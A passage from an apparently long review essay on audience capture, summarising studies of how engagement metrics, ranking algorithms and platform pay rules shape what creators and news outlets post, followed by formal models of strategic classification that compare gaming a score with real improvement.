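The study counts returning commenters, so it can partly separate a change in Brand from a change in his audience. Only 16% of the people who commented on the later videos on the day of release had also commented on the earlier videos in the sample, but they wrote 53% of the release-day comments and 31% of the 500 most-liked. The study does not examine Brand's personal opinions, so it cannot show whether his views changed or he was performing.

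Praise for Brand also increased, from 148 to 497 of the 1,000 top comments in each period, while the share of all comments that drew a reply fell from 28% to 4%. This would have made it harder for him to learn from the comments if he was wrong. Nine of the ten later videos passed a million views, compared with four of the earlier ten.

### Fieldwork among makers of viral videos

To tell whether creators have changed their views or are only performing, a researcher needs to know what they think off camera. For *Making Cringe Content*, Mears (2023) interviewed 60 people who make videos designed to go viral, spent time with them on set, and ran a page of her own. Many called their work "cringe", "silly" or "mindless". A singer joked that the price of her dignity online was $80,000 a month, and a filmmaker said he would make avant-garde work if people wanted it.

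These creators knew they were performing, but their own taste did little to restrain what they made. An actor described how, halfway through filming a sketch with a black policeman and a white criminal, the team swapped the roles because they expected viewers to have stronger feelings about a black criminal.

Some creators did not stay detached. One magician told Mears that he used to think his team made bad videos but came to think they made great entertainment, because people loved it. Mears calls this stage "fusion". It suggests that creators who start out performing can later change their views, so the two explanations may apply to the same person at different times. This supports Gurwinder's argument better than the Perry case does, although it relies on people's memories of what they used to think. Another magician resisted, saying that he worked for pleasure and to inspire people,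 and Mears treats him as the exception. Her interviews, like those with YouTube creators, probably miss most of the people who quit.

### Comparing many channels

The political scientist Kevin Munger used more than 15 years of data to compare a large sample of political YouTube channels, some belonging to larger media organisations and others independent and usually centred on one personality. The two groups differ significantly on several of the audience measures YouTube provides. Munger argues that demand creates its own supply, because YouTube automatically measures the audience and shows the results to creators, who adapt to them. He therefore describes YouTubers as "Creations" of their audiences.

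Munger deliberately describes patterns instead of testing causes, and channel survival remains a serious alternative to adaptation as an explanation for the comparison's results. Independent channels are cheap to start and easy to abandon. If many people try many styles and only the popular channels last, the remaining independent channels will closely match their audiences even if no creator adapts.

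Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, looked at timing. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far participants would support illegal or violent action for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. With participants' consent, the researchers also obtained records of the YouTube videos participants watched between the surveys. After excluding people with few videos on record, they identified 52 participants whose views had become markedly more extreme and 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

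The 34 channels that the 52 viewers favoured used 39.8% more angry language than channels they watched less than expected. Chandio and Nithyanand then tested whether changes in production came before or after changes in viewing. They used Granger causality, which tests whether the last few days of one series improve a forecast of the other beyond what the other's own past can predict. For the group that became more extreme, production helped predict viewing on three of six measures of language (anger, power and references to out-groups), while viewing helped predict production only for anger. They conclude that producers mostly lead their audiences, with a feedback loop for anger.

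That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers ran 24 of these tests and reported the time lag that gave the strongest result in each. Six results were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, or more when the strongest lag is chosen. In two of the six, viewing predicted production among people whose opinions were stable, so the evidence for audience capture is no stronger for the radicalising group than for ordinary viewers.

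News events could also explain the timing. When Russia invaded Ukraine, channels published at once and people watched over the following days, so production would have come first even if no channel had influenced anyone's taste. Chandio and Nithyanand acknowledge that their method cannot establish cause. The 34 channels included CNN, Fox and MSNBC, which have editors and newsrooms, so the result may not apply to someone filming alone at home.

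Malkamäki and Gronow (2026), in *Audience Capture, Selective Exposure, Affective Assimilation or Ideological Sorting?*, applied the idea of audience capture to news organisations. They analysed 107,005 Finnish Twitter posts from 2015 to 2023 that linked to news articles about climate change. They reasoned that if outlets were adapting to separate political audiences, those audiences should increasingly share links from different kinds of outlet. The proportion of active conservative users who posted at least one tabloid link in a three-month period rose from 34% in 2015 to 41% in late 2022. In the other two political groups, it stayed between 12% and 16%.

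Malkamäki and Gronow call this consistent with audience capture, but they note that it shows what readers shared, not what editors did. The tabloids could have published the same mix of stories throughout. The proportion of conservative users sharing mainstream outlets also rose, from 41% to 48%, as one would expect if they had simply begun posting more links about climate change.

None of these studies can separate all four explanations. The Brand study comes closest to showing whether the creator or the audience changed, and only Mears's fieldwork can distinguish performance from belief. To rule out survival, researchers would have to follow every channel from its start, including those that close. To test whether audiences cause the drift, they would also need feedback that varies for reasons unrelated to the creator's choices. *Audience Capture* (Jurg, Tuters and colleagues, 2024) compares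 Dave Rubin's transcripts and video titles with his viewers' comments. This comparison can show who raised a subject first, but not whether Rubin believed what he said.

### How viewers and the ranker act together

A creator's content can drift even if viewers never ask for a change. Suppose a cooking channel posts a video about a feud with another cook. If 100 of the first 1,000 viewers comment, compared with 50 for a recipe, the ranker will predict more engagement and show the feud video to more people, especially those who have enjoyed other feuds. Some of them subscribe, so the next feud video starts with a larger and more receptive audience. The next recipe also goes to these new subscribers, who did not come for recipes and may ignore it. The creator sees feuds outperform recipes and concludes that the audience wants feuds.

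A channel's audience can come to prefer feuds even though no viewer's taste has changed. The creator chose the first feud, the recommendation algorithm showed it to people who liked it, and their arrival changed the audience's average taste. This is why there is often no single answer to whether creators lead their audiences or follow them.

Money strengthens the signal. YouTube pays channels above a certain size 55% of the advertising revenue from their videos and 45% from Shorts, its short clips, according to *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025). The ranker's weights also determine which viewers count most. Jurg and colleagues cite a study by Munger and Joseph Phillips, which found that alt-right videos had the highest ratio of comments to views on right-wing YouTube from 2014 to 2018. A ranker that weights comments heavily, as Facebook's did after 2018, would favour what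 such talkative groups like over what a larger, quieter audience likes.

### Drift without an audience

An AI judge could produce a similar drift without an audience if people saw its scores often. A student might submit each draft of an essay to a language model that gives slightly higher scores to a confident tone, and get her score within seconds. She makes one small change at a time and keeps it if the score rises. After 20 drafts she may have kept ten changes, many of them to tone, because tone is easier to change than an argument. This can happen without her knowing what raises the score or trying to game it. If she received only one score a term, she would have almost no chance to drift in this way.

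Mears's interviews suggest that scores can motivate people even when they feel little connection to the audience. The viral video makers kept their distance from viewers, and one compared his numbers to a casino, with every bad set a new problem to solve. But those numbers still counted human reactions, so the comparison with a language-model judge is only an analogy. It is also unclear whether a score from software could reshape someone's sense of self the way Gurwinder believes strangers' attention does.

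The drift might also be more limited for people judged by AI. An audience changes along with the creator, as the feuding cook's did, so there may always be a more extreme video to make. A language model's preferences stay fixed until its developers update it, so a student who has satisfied them gains nothing by going further. Survival, however, can change a group without frequent scores or adaptation. If an employer screens applicants with the same model for years, its staff will increasingly resemble what the model prefers, even if no applicant changes their application.

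## Platform records and field experiments on what creators change

The case histories do not show whether attention causes creators to change, but a platform can test this by promoting the posts of randomly chosen people and comparing what they do next with what people whose posts were not promoted do. Platforms also change their ranking or pay rules on known dates, which lets researchers compare affected creators with similar creators who were not affected. These studies provide much better evidence about how many posts creators make than about what the posts contain. The most quoted finding about what creators post comes from a company document, not an experiment.

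### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product managers would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He said research had shown that passively consuming media, notably video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. According to internal memos reported by Hagey and Horwitz in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, September 2021), Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

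Facebook called the new goal "meaningful social interactions" and measured its success in points. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5. A significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. The company then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

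Leaving the multipliers aside, a post with 1,000 likes scores 1,000. A post with 100 likes and 60 long comments scores 100 + (60 × 30) = 1,900, though at most 160 people responded to it. Long comments counted the same whether people were arguing or thanking the author. Facebook organised its News Feed to produce as many of these interactions as possible. One component, "downstream MSI", raised a post if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

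In the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about the site's list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted all those comments as significant, they carried the same weight as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's videos, self-care articles and animal stories struggled to find an audience, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018.

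Political parties told Facebook much the same, according to a report two of its researchers wrote in April 2019 after a trip to the European Union. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly blamed the algorithm change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post story reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021).

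The Polish figure is weaker evidence than its precision suggests. It is the party staff's own estimate, no count of posts has been published to support it, and Facebook's documents do not name the party. A party that has become more negative also has a motive to blame the algorithm. Parties tend to attack each other more during campaigns, and Poland held local elections in October 2018 and was heading for European and national elections in 2019.

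On the other hand, the party was admitting something unflattering to a company that could look up its posts, and Facebook's researchers had little reason to exaggerate the harm done by their employer's product. It is credible that some parties deliberately posted more attacks because attacks worked, but nobody knows how large the shift was or how much of it came from the ranking change. Counting one party's negative posts before and after January 2018, and comparing them with its leaflets from the same years, would help answer both questions.

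Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and pointed to research showing that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. He was answering a broader claim than the Polish party's, since a party can change its posts without changing a country's politics. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, said the newspaper's series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations", though he accepted that it was legitimate to hold the company to account. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding the point about creators when he said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation.

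In the spring of 2020 the company reduced the formula's downstream component for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Staff proposed going further. Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it noticeably reduced interactions, according to an April 2020 memo. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

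Outsiders' records from this period mostly describe the audience's behaviour. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose 43% in 15 months, according to the risk-protection firm Constella Intelligence, but the count starts from the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which alone could explain the rise. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that local Republican groups in the United States received much more engagement after the change even though local Democratic groups posted more often, but a group can gain engagement this way without changing its posts.

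Creators can also lose much of their reach without changing what they do. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) followed 40 news organisations through 5.2 million posts, with 21 non-news pages for comparison. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, and a drop in the number of news posts does not explain the fall. What succeeded on a platform is therefore weak evidence of what its creators tried to do.

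### Experiments on how much people post

The largest randomised test of whether engagement changes people's behaviour ran on Twitter in September 2021. Mummalaneni and colleagues analysed 4.9 million users who had tweeted during a two-week period. The experiment randomly assigned a third of them to a boosted group, and Twitter's ranker multiplied the score of everything they posted by 16. A tweet with a 2% predicted chance of engagement was therefore ranked as if it had a 32% chance. Users did not know which group they were in and could not see how many people had been shown their tweets, so they could react only to the likes, replies and retweets they received. The researchers measured what users did over the following two weeks.

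The boost had very uneven effects. Boosted users received 724 engagements on average and the others 269, but the median was 8 in both groups, because most people's tweets drew few responses wherever they appeared in the feed. In the next two weeks, boosted users spent about six minutes (roughly 1%) longer on Twitter than the others, or about 0.8 seconds per extra engagement.

That simple division gives most weight to the users who gained the most engagement. They typically already had a large audience, so one more like may mean very little to them. Mummalaneni and colleagues therefore used a second model, which estimates a separate effect for each kind of user from characteristics such as follower count, past activity and country. They estimated that the average user spent 8.4 seconds longer on Twitter for each extra engagement. For the top 1%, the increase was more than 2.12 minutes, about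 19 times the median. For at least a quarter of users, the model estimated that more engagement slightly reduced their time on Twitter.

These per-engagement figures range from 0.8 to 8.4 seconds depending on the model, whereas the six-minute figure comes directly from the random assignment. It is more certain that most people barely respond to extra engagement, while a few respond a great deal. The most responsive users had more followers and older accounts but logged in on fewer days. This pattern fits lapsed users drawn back by unexpected attention better than professionals who already post every day.

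Each additional engagement also led people to write an estimated 0.042 more tweets, or about one for every 24 engagements, and to give 0.054 more likes to others. Boosted users may also have gained followers, who could have encouraged them independently of the likes. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no systematic sign that this had biased their estimates, but say they cannot rule it out completely.

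Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, found a much bigger response among people whose posts did unusually well. He used nearly all posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2005 to 2022, more than two billion. Reddit does not pay its users, and most are anonymous, so neither money nor fame among friends is likely to explain why someone posts more. Srinivasan looked at the first time each user "went viral", which he defined generously as reaching 21 upvotes (Reddit's version of likes, minus downvotes), enough to put a post in the top fifth. He compared these users with others around the time of a randomly chosen ordinary post.

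Before their first hit, authors posted 0.037 times a day, or about once every 27 days. Over the following month they posted 183% more often, or about once every ten days. The average score of their later posts did not change, so they were not just posting more by posting worse material. Hits with 21 to 26 upvotes had about the same effect as hits with more than 531, so most of the effect seems to come from the first few signs of approval.

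The main worry about this comparison is that an author may have a hit because she has become keener or better at posting, and would have posted more anyway. Srinivasan replies that posting jumped the day after the hit and then faded, whereas growing skill should produce a steady rise. Posting also rose slightly in the two days before the hit, as one would expect if people are more likely to succeed when they are posting more, but this rise was much smaller than the jump that followed. On TikTok, he found that posts per day rose 190% after a first hit, among nine thousand creators. Some of those creators could hope to earn money or recognition, so the pleasure of being noticed doesn't explain the whole increase.

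Srinivasan also ran an experiment that gave Reddit users small amounts of attention at random. He used a thousand accounts to post comments written by the technology behind ChatGPT, and he tracked about 90,000 people. Those who received three comments produced 15% more posts over the next week, with each post weighted by its score. Those who received six produced no more than usual. Other users were more likely to downvote the comments in the six-comment group or to accuse the accounts of being bots. People evidently cared what sort of attention they got, since well-received comments increased posting and badly received ones reduced it.

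Other platforms also show a real effect that varies greatly between people. In *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, Huang and Narayanan (2020) studied Behance, a site where artists show their work. From a pool of artists whose work curators had already judged good enough to feature, they chose at random whose work would be displayed prominently during the next two months or so. The featured artists posted more. Because Adobe owns Behance, Huang and Narayanan could also see that some of these artists used Adobe's design software more. The artists were therefore making new work as well as publishing things they already had. Artists who had received less recognition in the past responded more, and the increase in activity faded faster than the increase in attention.

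Experience also mattered on Reddit. *Posting Politics* (2025), a Columbia University doctoral dissertation, reports field experiments with Reddit Awards, which users give to comments or posts they like. Awards seemed to encourage newcomers to comment more but did little for veterans, with weak evidence of the reverse for original posts. An earlier Facebook experiment, which Srinivasan describes, found that 10% more likes and comments led people to create only 0.7% more posts.

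These studies probably understate some effects on people who earn their living from posting and overstate others. Professionals watch their numbers more closely than casual users do and have more to gain from reacting to them. But they may already post as often as they can, so any reaction would have to be a change in what they post rather than how often.

### Records of what people post

Studies of posting frequency don't capture changes in what creators post. If a creator replaced half her cat pictures with angry political posts but kept posting at the same rate, these studies would record no change. Evidence on changes in content is scarcer, because researchers have to classify each post, and less reliable, because most of it comes from records in which nobody varied the feedback at random.

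The most thorough of these studies covers American news. Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023), in *Metrics in action*, collected 2.23 million Facebook posts that 29 news outlets published from 2015 to 2019. Software grouped the posts from each month into topics according to the words that tended to occur together, producing 1,005 topics in all. For each outlet and topic, the researchers asked whether high engagement one day predicted more coverage the next. In simplified form, their model is:

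coverage tomorrow = b × log(engagement today) + the outlet's coverage today + all outlets' coverage today + all outlets' engagement today + fixed differences

The line above leaves out the coefficients on the other terms. "Engagement today" means engagement with the outlet's posts on the topic relative to the average for all posts that day, and the fixed differences account for some outlets, topics and dates having more coverage than others. The coefficient b measures responsiveness. If b is zero, an outlet's coverage tomorrow does not depend on how readers reacted today, once the other terms are accounted for.

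When engagement with a topic doubled, the outlet's coverage of it rose by a tiny 0.02 standard deviations the next day, and the effect was no longer significant after the fourth day. An outlet's existing coverage mattered far more, since about two thirds of any difference in coverage carried over to the following day. Breitbart, the most responsive outlet, increased its coverage by 0.07 standard deviations. Outlets with more conservative audiences were more responsive on average, but only a handful, including Breitbart and the Washington Examiner, accounted for this pattern.

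Across the whole sample, outlets did not react most strongly to engagement with entertainment and partisan politics, contrary to what Mukerjee and colleagues had expected. More conservative outlets were more responsive on partisan topics but not on entertainment, though again a few outlets at the conservative end accounted for most of the difference.

A developing story can produce the same result without any editor looking at the numbers. If a plane crashes on Monday, readers may comment heavily, and the outlet may publish more on Tuesday because investigators have found the flight recorder. Controlling for what every outlet covered removes much of this problem, but not if the story matters mainly to one outlet's readers. The model can also miss real responses because it tracks topics, so an outlet that covered immigration as often as before but in angrier language would count as unresponsive.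 A measure like this could have missed the Polish party's reported shift toward attacks.

*How Social Media Metrics Shape News Production* (2026), a replication study by other researchers, appeared in January in the International Journal of Press/Politics. Rongxin Ouyang also studied the question, and in June presented an analysis of 2.2 million Facebook posts and 4.5 million tweets from the same five years at a conference. Bruns (2026) summarised the presentation in *Introducing the Bartik Instrument*. Economists developed the Bartik instrument to study local employment. It uses only the part of a town's job growth that national trends would predict from its mix of industries, which leaves out purely local causes. Applied to news, it is meant to isolate changes in engagement that did not originate with the outlet.

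Ouyang found that coverage and engagement influenced each other. The influence was unequal in the two directions on Facebook but not on Twitter. A few ideological outliers may account for the differences between outlets, which is consistent with Mukerjee and colleagues' earlier findings. The pattern also varied over time, especially around the 2016 American presidential election.

Editors can change how they present a story as well as which subjects they cover. Lamot, Kreutz and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *We Rewrote This Title*, examined 10,579 news items and found that outlets commonly rewrote their headlines for Facebook, which takes little effort because the article itself can stay the same. Mukerjee and colleagues describe a Belgian study in which five outlets were more likely to publish soft news, such as lifestyle and travel stories, on Facebook than on their own websites. They also describe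 an experiment in which journalists gave items with better audience figures a more prominent place on a web page, but only if the items were soft news. Professional norms apparently kept the journalists from doing the same with hard news.

There is little randomised evidence on content. In a 2022 experiment by Burtch and others on Reddit, awards made people post more, and their posts were less novel, as one would expect of people who had just learned what others like. This gives firmer support to the claim that creators repeat their hits, because the awards did not depend on the creators' own choices. But an award is a rarer and more explicit signal than a like.

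Several randomized experiments on different platforms have found that attention makes people post more, so the evidence for that effect is strong. There is weaker evidence that engagement changes what people post. It consists of smaller effects, records that news events can confound, and the testimony of people such as Peretti and the Polish party's staff. Research on creators' income has come closer to filling this gap, because changes in pay rules affect some channels but not other similar ones, so researchers can compare them.

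### Changes to YouTube's pay rules

In 2017 companies withdrew their advertisements from YouTube after some had run beside hate speech and other objectionable videos. Creators called this the "Adpocalypse". YouTube responded in early 2018 by raising the entry requirements for its partner programme, which gives creators a share of advertising revenue. A channel now needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year, and YouTube removed existing members who fell short.

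A channel with 990 subscribers is much like one with 1,010, so if their behaviour diverges after the change, losing partner status is the likely cause. Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023) used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study German channels in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*. Creators just below the cutoff then uploaded less often than those just above it, and their videos were of lower quality and less varied.

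These creators could have regained their place by gaining a few more subscribers, which gave them a reason to work harder, but on balance they put in less effort. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues found that lost income could not explain the differences between mainstream and niche creators, or between experienced and newer ones. They suggest that losing partner status also discouraged people. The result applies most directly to small channels near the threshold and gives little evidence about channels with a million subscribers.

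In a second change, from January 2020 YouTube switched off personalised advertising, personalised recommendations, comments and several other features on videos made for children. Its parent company had agreed in September 2019 to pay $170 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. Before the change, some creators had tested videos without personalised advertising and seen their ad prices fall by 60% to 90%.

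Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, compared children's channels with others in a sample of 5,066 large American YouTube channels, using 1.8 million videos from July 2018 to December 2020. The title refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. After the change, children's channels released 18% fewer videos. The share of original material in their videos fell by 11%, as creators reused more of their old footage, for example in compilations. Creators also wrote their own captions 27% less often, relying more on YouTube's error-prone software, and viewers' ratings fell by 10%.

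Channels that made videos for both children and adults could also change the mix. They reduced the share of their videos aimed at children by 36%, or 9.5 percentage points, while channels devoted to children reduced it by only 2.7 points. Creators seem to have moved away from the less profitable videos when they had an alternative, and cut costs when they did not. This is some of the clearest evidence that platform incentives change what creators make as well as how much.

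The study cannot show which incentive was responsible, because children's videos lost personalised advertising and personalised recommendations on the same day. The pandemic also began within weeks and may have affected children's channels differently from others. But a separate study of 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries, which Johnson and colleagues cite, found a similar fall in the supply of children's videos.

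Creators also had to declare which of their videos were for children, and YouTube checked with software that looked for child actors, toys, songs and similar signs. The Federal Trade Commission warned that an unlabelled children's video could cost its maker up to $42,530. Such software may not distinguish a children's video from a video about toys for adult collectors, so the penalty gave creators near the boundary another reason to avoid the subject.

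Length is a third case, and here creators knew the exact rule, whereas an opaque ranker gives them only a rough idea of how long a video should be. For years YouTube allowed advertising breaks in the middle of a video only if it lasted at least ten minutes, and in July 2020 it lowered the minimum to eight. Before the change, a creator with eight minutes of material had a reason to stretch it to ten. Padding the video is gaming, while filling the extra time with something worth watching is improvement.

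YouTube creators who increased the advertising in their videos became less likely to copy mainstream content, according to earlier work by Kerkhof that Abou El-Komboz and colleagues cite. Kerkhof attributes this to competition. If twenty channels cover the same football match, viewers can leave the one with the most advertising breaks, so a creator who wants to run more breaks does better with a subject that few others cover. But another study that Abou El-Komboz and colleagues cite found that bloggers who began to share advertising revenue moved toward popular topics and improved the quality of their content. Whether advertising moves creators toward or away from popular subjects apparently depends on how crowded those subjects already are.

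### Mass-produced AI video

The creators in all these studies had to put some work into each post. By 2025 AI tools could write, voice and illustrate a video in minutes, and some operators began uploading such videos in bulk. Critics call the result "AI slop". The Guardian reported that nine of the 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated videos. In November the video-editing company Kapwing looked at the 100 most popular channels in each country, 15,000 channels in all, and found 278 that posted only such material, with a combined total of about 63 billion views. It also opened a new account, and 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it were AI-generated.

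When videos are cheap to make, a creator can profit from an opaque ranker without understanding it. Suppose an operator pays $2 to make each video, and one video in 100 earns $400 while the rest earn nothing. A hundred videos cost $200 and bring in $400, so the operator profits without knowing why one succeeded. Someone who spends a week on each video doesn't have time for 99 failures and has to guess what will work. The operator also doesn't need to adapt in the usual sense, since each batch can copy the videos that the ranker promoted in the last one. Much of the growth in AI video probably came from new channels like this, not from established creators who changed their methods.

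YouTube has acted mainly through pay. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule the "inauthentic content" rule and clarified that it covers mass-produced and repetitive videos, such as those made from a template with little variation. Creators may use AI, but a channel that breaks the rule can lose its share of ad revenue. YouTube described the change as minor because such videos had never qualified for payment. In a January 2026 letter, its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company was building on its systems against spam and clickbait to reduce the spread of low-quality AI video. He also reported that more than a million channels a day had used YouTube's AI creation tools in December.

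When Kapwing checked again that month, 16 of the 100 most-subscribed channels on its list had gone. Removal is a much heavier penalty for someone who has spent ten years building an audience than for an operator who can open another channel and refill it within days, so the rule may deter careful creators more than the people it is aimed at. Withholding payment avoids part of this problem, because a new channel must again reach YouTube's subscriber and viewing thresholds before it earns advertising revenue.

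## Formal models of gaming and improvement

Field data rarely show why some people respond to a score by gaming it and others by improving. Strategic classification, the mathematical study of scoring rules when people change their measured features to score better, treats the choice as depending mainly on how much effort, time or money each option takes. Its models leave out a great deal, but researchers can use them to work out who gains and who loses when a judge becomes stricter or keeps its rule secret.

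### A game between a judge and the people it scores

The number of books in a family's home is a good predictor of how well the children do at school. If a school chose its pupils by counting books, parents could fill an attic with unread ones. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players called Jury and Contestant.

Jury moves first and publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant stands for everyone the rule will score. Having seen the rule, each person with features x can switch to other features y at a cost, and picks the y that gives the highest value of:

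f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and −1 if it rejects y, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y. Being accepted rather than rejected is therefore worth 2, so a person whom the rule would reject changes only if she can get accepted at a cost below 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it looks for the rule that will work best after everyone has responded. The model counts every change as gaming, so it treats a family that reads its new books the same as one that stores them in the attic.

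A small invented example shows how the costs work. An employer scores applicants on the quality of their experience and on how many keywords from the job advertisement their résumés contain:

score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × keywords

The pass mark is 0.6. A unit of quality costs an applicant 3, in time or money, and a unit of keywords costs 1. An applicant with quality of 0.5 and keywords of 0.25 scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40, which is 0.20 short. She can make up the difference with 0.20 / 0.4 = 0.5 units of keywords, at a cost of 0.5, or with 0.20 / 0.6 = 0.33 units of quality, at a cost of 1.0. The keywords cost half as much, even though each unit adds less to the score.

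Because quality takes three times as much effort as keywords, improving it raises a creator's score more per unit of effort only if its weight is more than three times the weight of keywords. Since the two weights sum to 1, the weight of quality must be above 0.75.

| Weight of quality | Applicant's starting score | Cost of passing by keywords | Cost of passing by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
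| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.25 | 0.42 |

The weight that quality needs depends on how much more effort it takes to improve quality than to add keywords. If a chatbot cuts the effort of adding keywords from 1 unit to 0.1 and improving quality still takes 3, quality needs a weight of about 0.97 before improving it becomes the easier way to raise a score.

### Planning for gaming, and who pays for it

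An employer can also respond by raising the pass mark. Suppose that the original weights apply, that a score of 0.6 on an unaltered résumé separates suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, and that passing is worth 0.6 to everybody. Applicants will then add up to 0.6 units of keywords, which raises a score by at most 0.24. An employer who expects this can move the pass mark to 0.84. The applicant who started at 0.40 would need 1.1 units, which is more than passing is worth to her, so she leaves her résumé alone and fails. Someone who started at 0.60 can still just pass by adding 0.6 units.

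Hardt and colleagues also change the weights. When each unit of a feature takes a fixed amount of effort to add, and lowering one feature offsets the effort of raising another, their method weights features in proportion to the effort they take. In the example, the weights become 0.75 for quality and 0.25 for keywords, so raising the score takes the same effort through either feature. They tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an estimate of what spammers lose when they alter a message. It classified messages more accurately than a standard method even when there was little gaming and the estimates were wrong.

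The higher pass mark also burdens people who were suitable all along. Take three suitable applicants whose untouched scores are 0.60, 0.72 and 0.90. With the pass mark at 0.6, they all pass without spending anything. With the mark at 0.84, they must spend 0.6, 0.3 and nothing on keywords, an average of 0.3, to get the same result. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this average the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule more accurate than the best rule that ignores gaming also increases the burden. They recommend that judges consider pass marks between the two extremes.

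The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to adapt. If adding keywords takes twice as much effort for applicants writing in a second language, the suitable applicant who started at 0.60 would need an effort of 1.2 to pass, and she gives up. Milli and colleagues show that the difference in burden between two such groups grows as the pass mark rises. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, they found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a stricter threshold would add more to the burden on black borrowers. They had to assume how much effort it takes to raise a score by one point, so their calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

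A feed has no fixed pass mark, but competition can similarly raise the score a video needs to be recommended. If every rival channel adopts sensational titles, a creator who uses plain ones has to switch to keep her place in the feed.

### When a rule can reward real effort

Raising the weight of quality above 0.75 solves the employer's problem only if the employer can measure quality. A judge usually sees a stand-in, such as a test mark or a well-written paragraph. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, separate what people do from what the judge observes. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more observable features, and the judge turns the features into a score.

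Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying raises both the test mark and the homework mark by 2 points, while an hour of cheating raises the test mark by 3 and an hour of copying raises the homework mark by 3. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises the grade most. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies, even though studying is not the quickest way to raise either mark.

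This works because studying is hard to replace. To match the marks from an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. If cheating and copying each produced 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough, saving her 12 minutes. No grading scheme could then get her to spend all her time studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle to inducing the desired effort. They also prove that if any scheme in which better marks never lower the grade can induce that effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

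An employer therefore gains little from a more elaborate formula if applicants can easily fake everything it measures. Suppose a language-model judge infers quality from fluent writing, and a unit of fluent writing takes an applicant 1 unit of effort while a unit of real experience takes 3. Then greater weight on "quality" only rewards polishing. The employer needs to measure something that real experience improves and polishing does not, such as performance on a supervised task. A platform can similarly measure both a restaurant's reviews and its visits. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to visit, but better food increases both.

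Stricter rules can also push people toward improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who can game, improve or do nothing. They assume that improving takes more effort than gaming but is likely to raise a score further. They find that a firm that plans for these responses sets a stricter threshold, which steers unqualified people toward improvement.

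In the résumé example, a strict pass mark encourages improvement only when passing is worth enough. Suppose keywords can't go above 1 and passing is worth 2. With a pass mark of 0.6, the applicant who started at 0.40 adds keywords and doesn't improve her quality. With a mark of 0.84, filling her résumé with keywords raises her score only to 0.70, so she has to get the remaining 0.14 by adding 0.23 units of quality. Her total cost is 1.45, which is less than passing is worth. If passing is worth only 0.6, she gives up at the same mark.

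Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also simulated fairness rules on data they built from credit-score statistics. When a firm equalised outcomes between groups without planning for people's responses, it sometimes weakened the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. Firms that planned for these responses could meet the same requirement and keep the incentive.

### Secret rules and published rules

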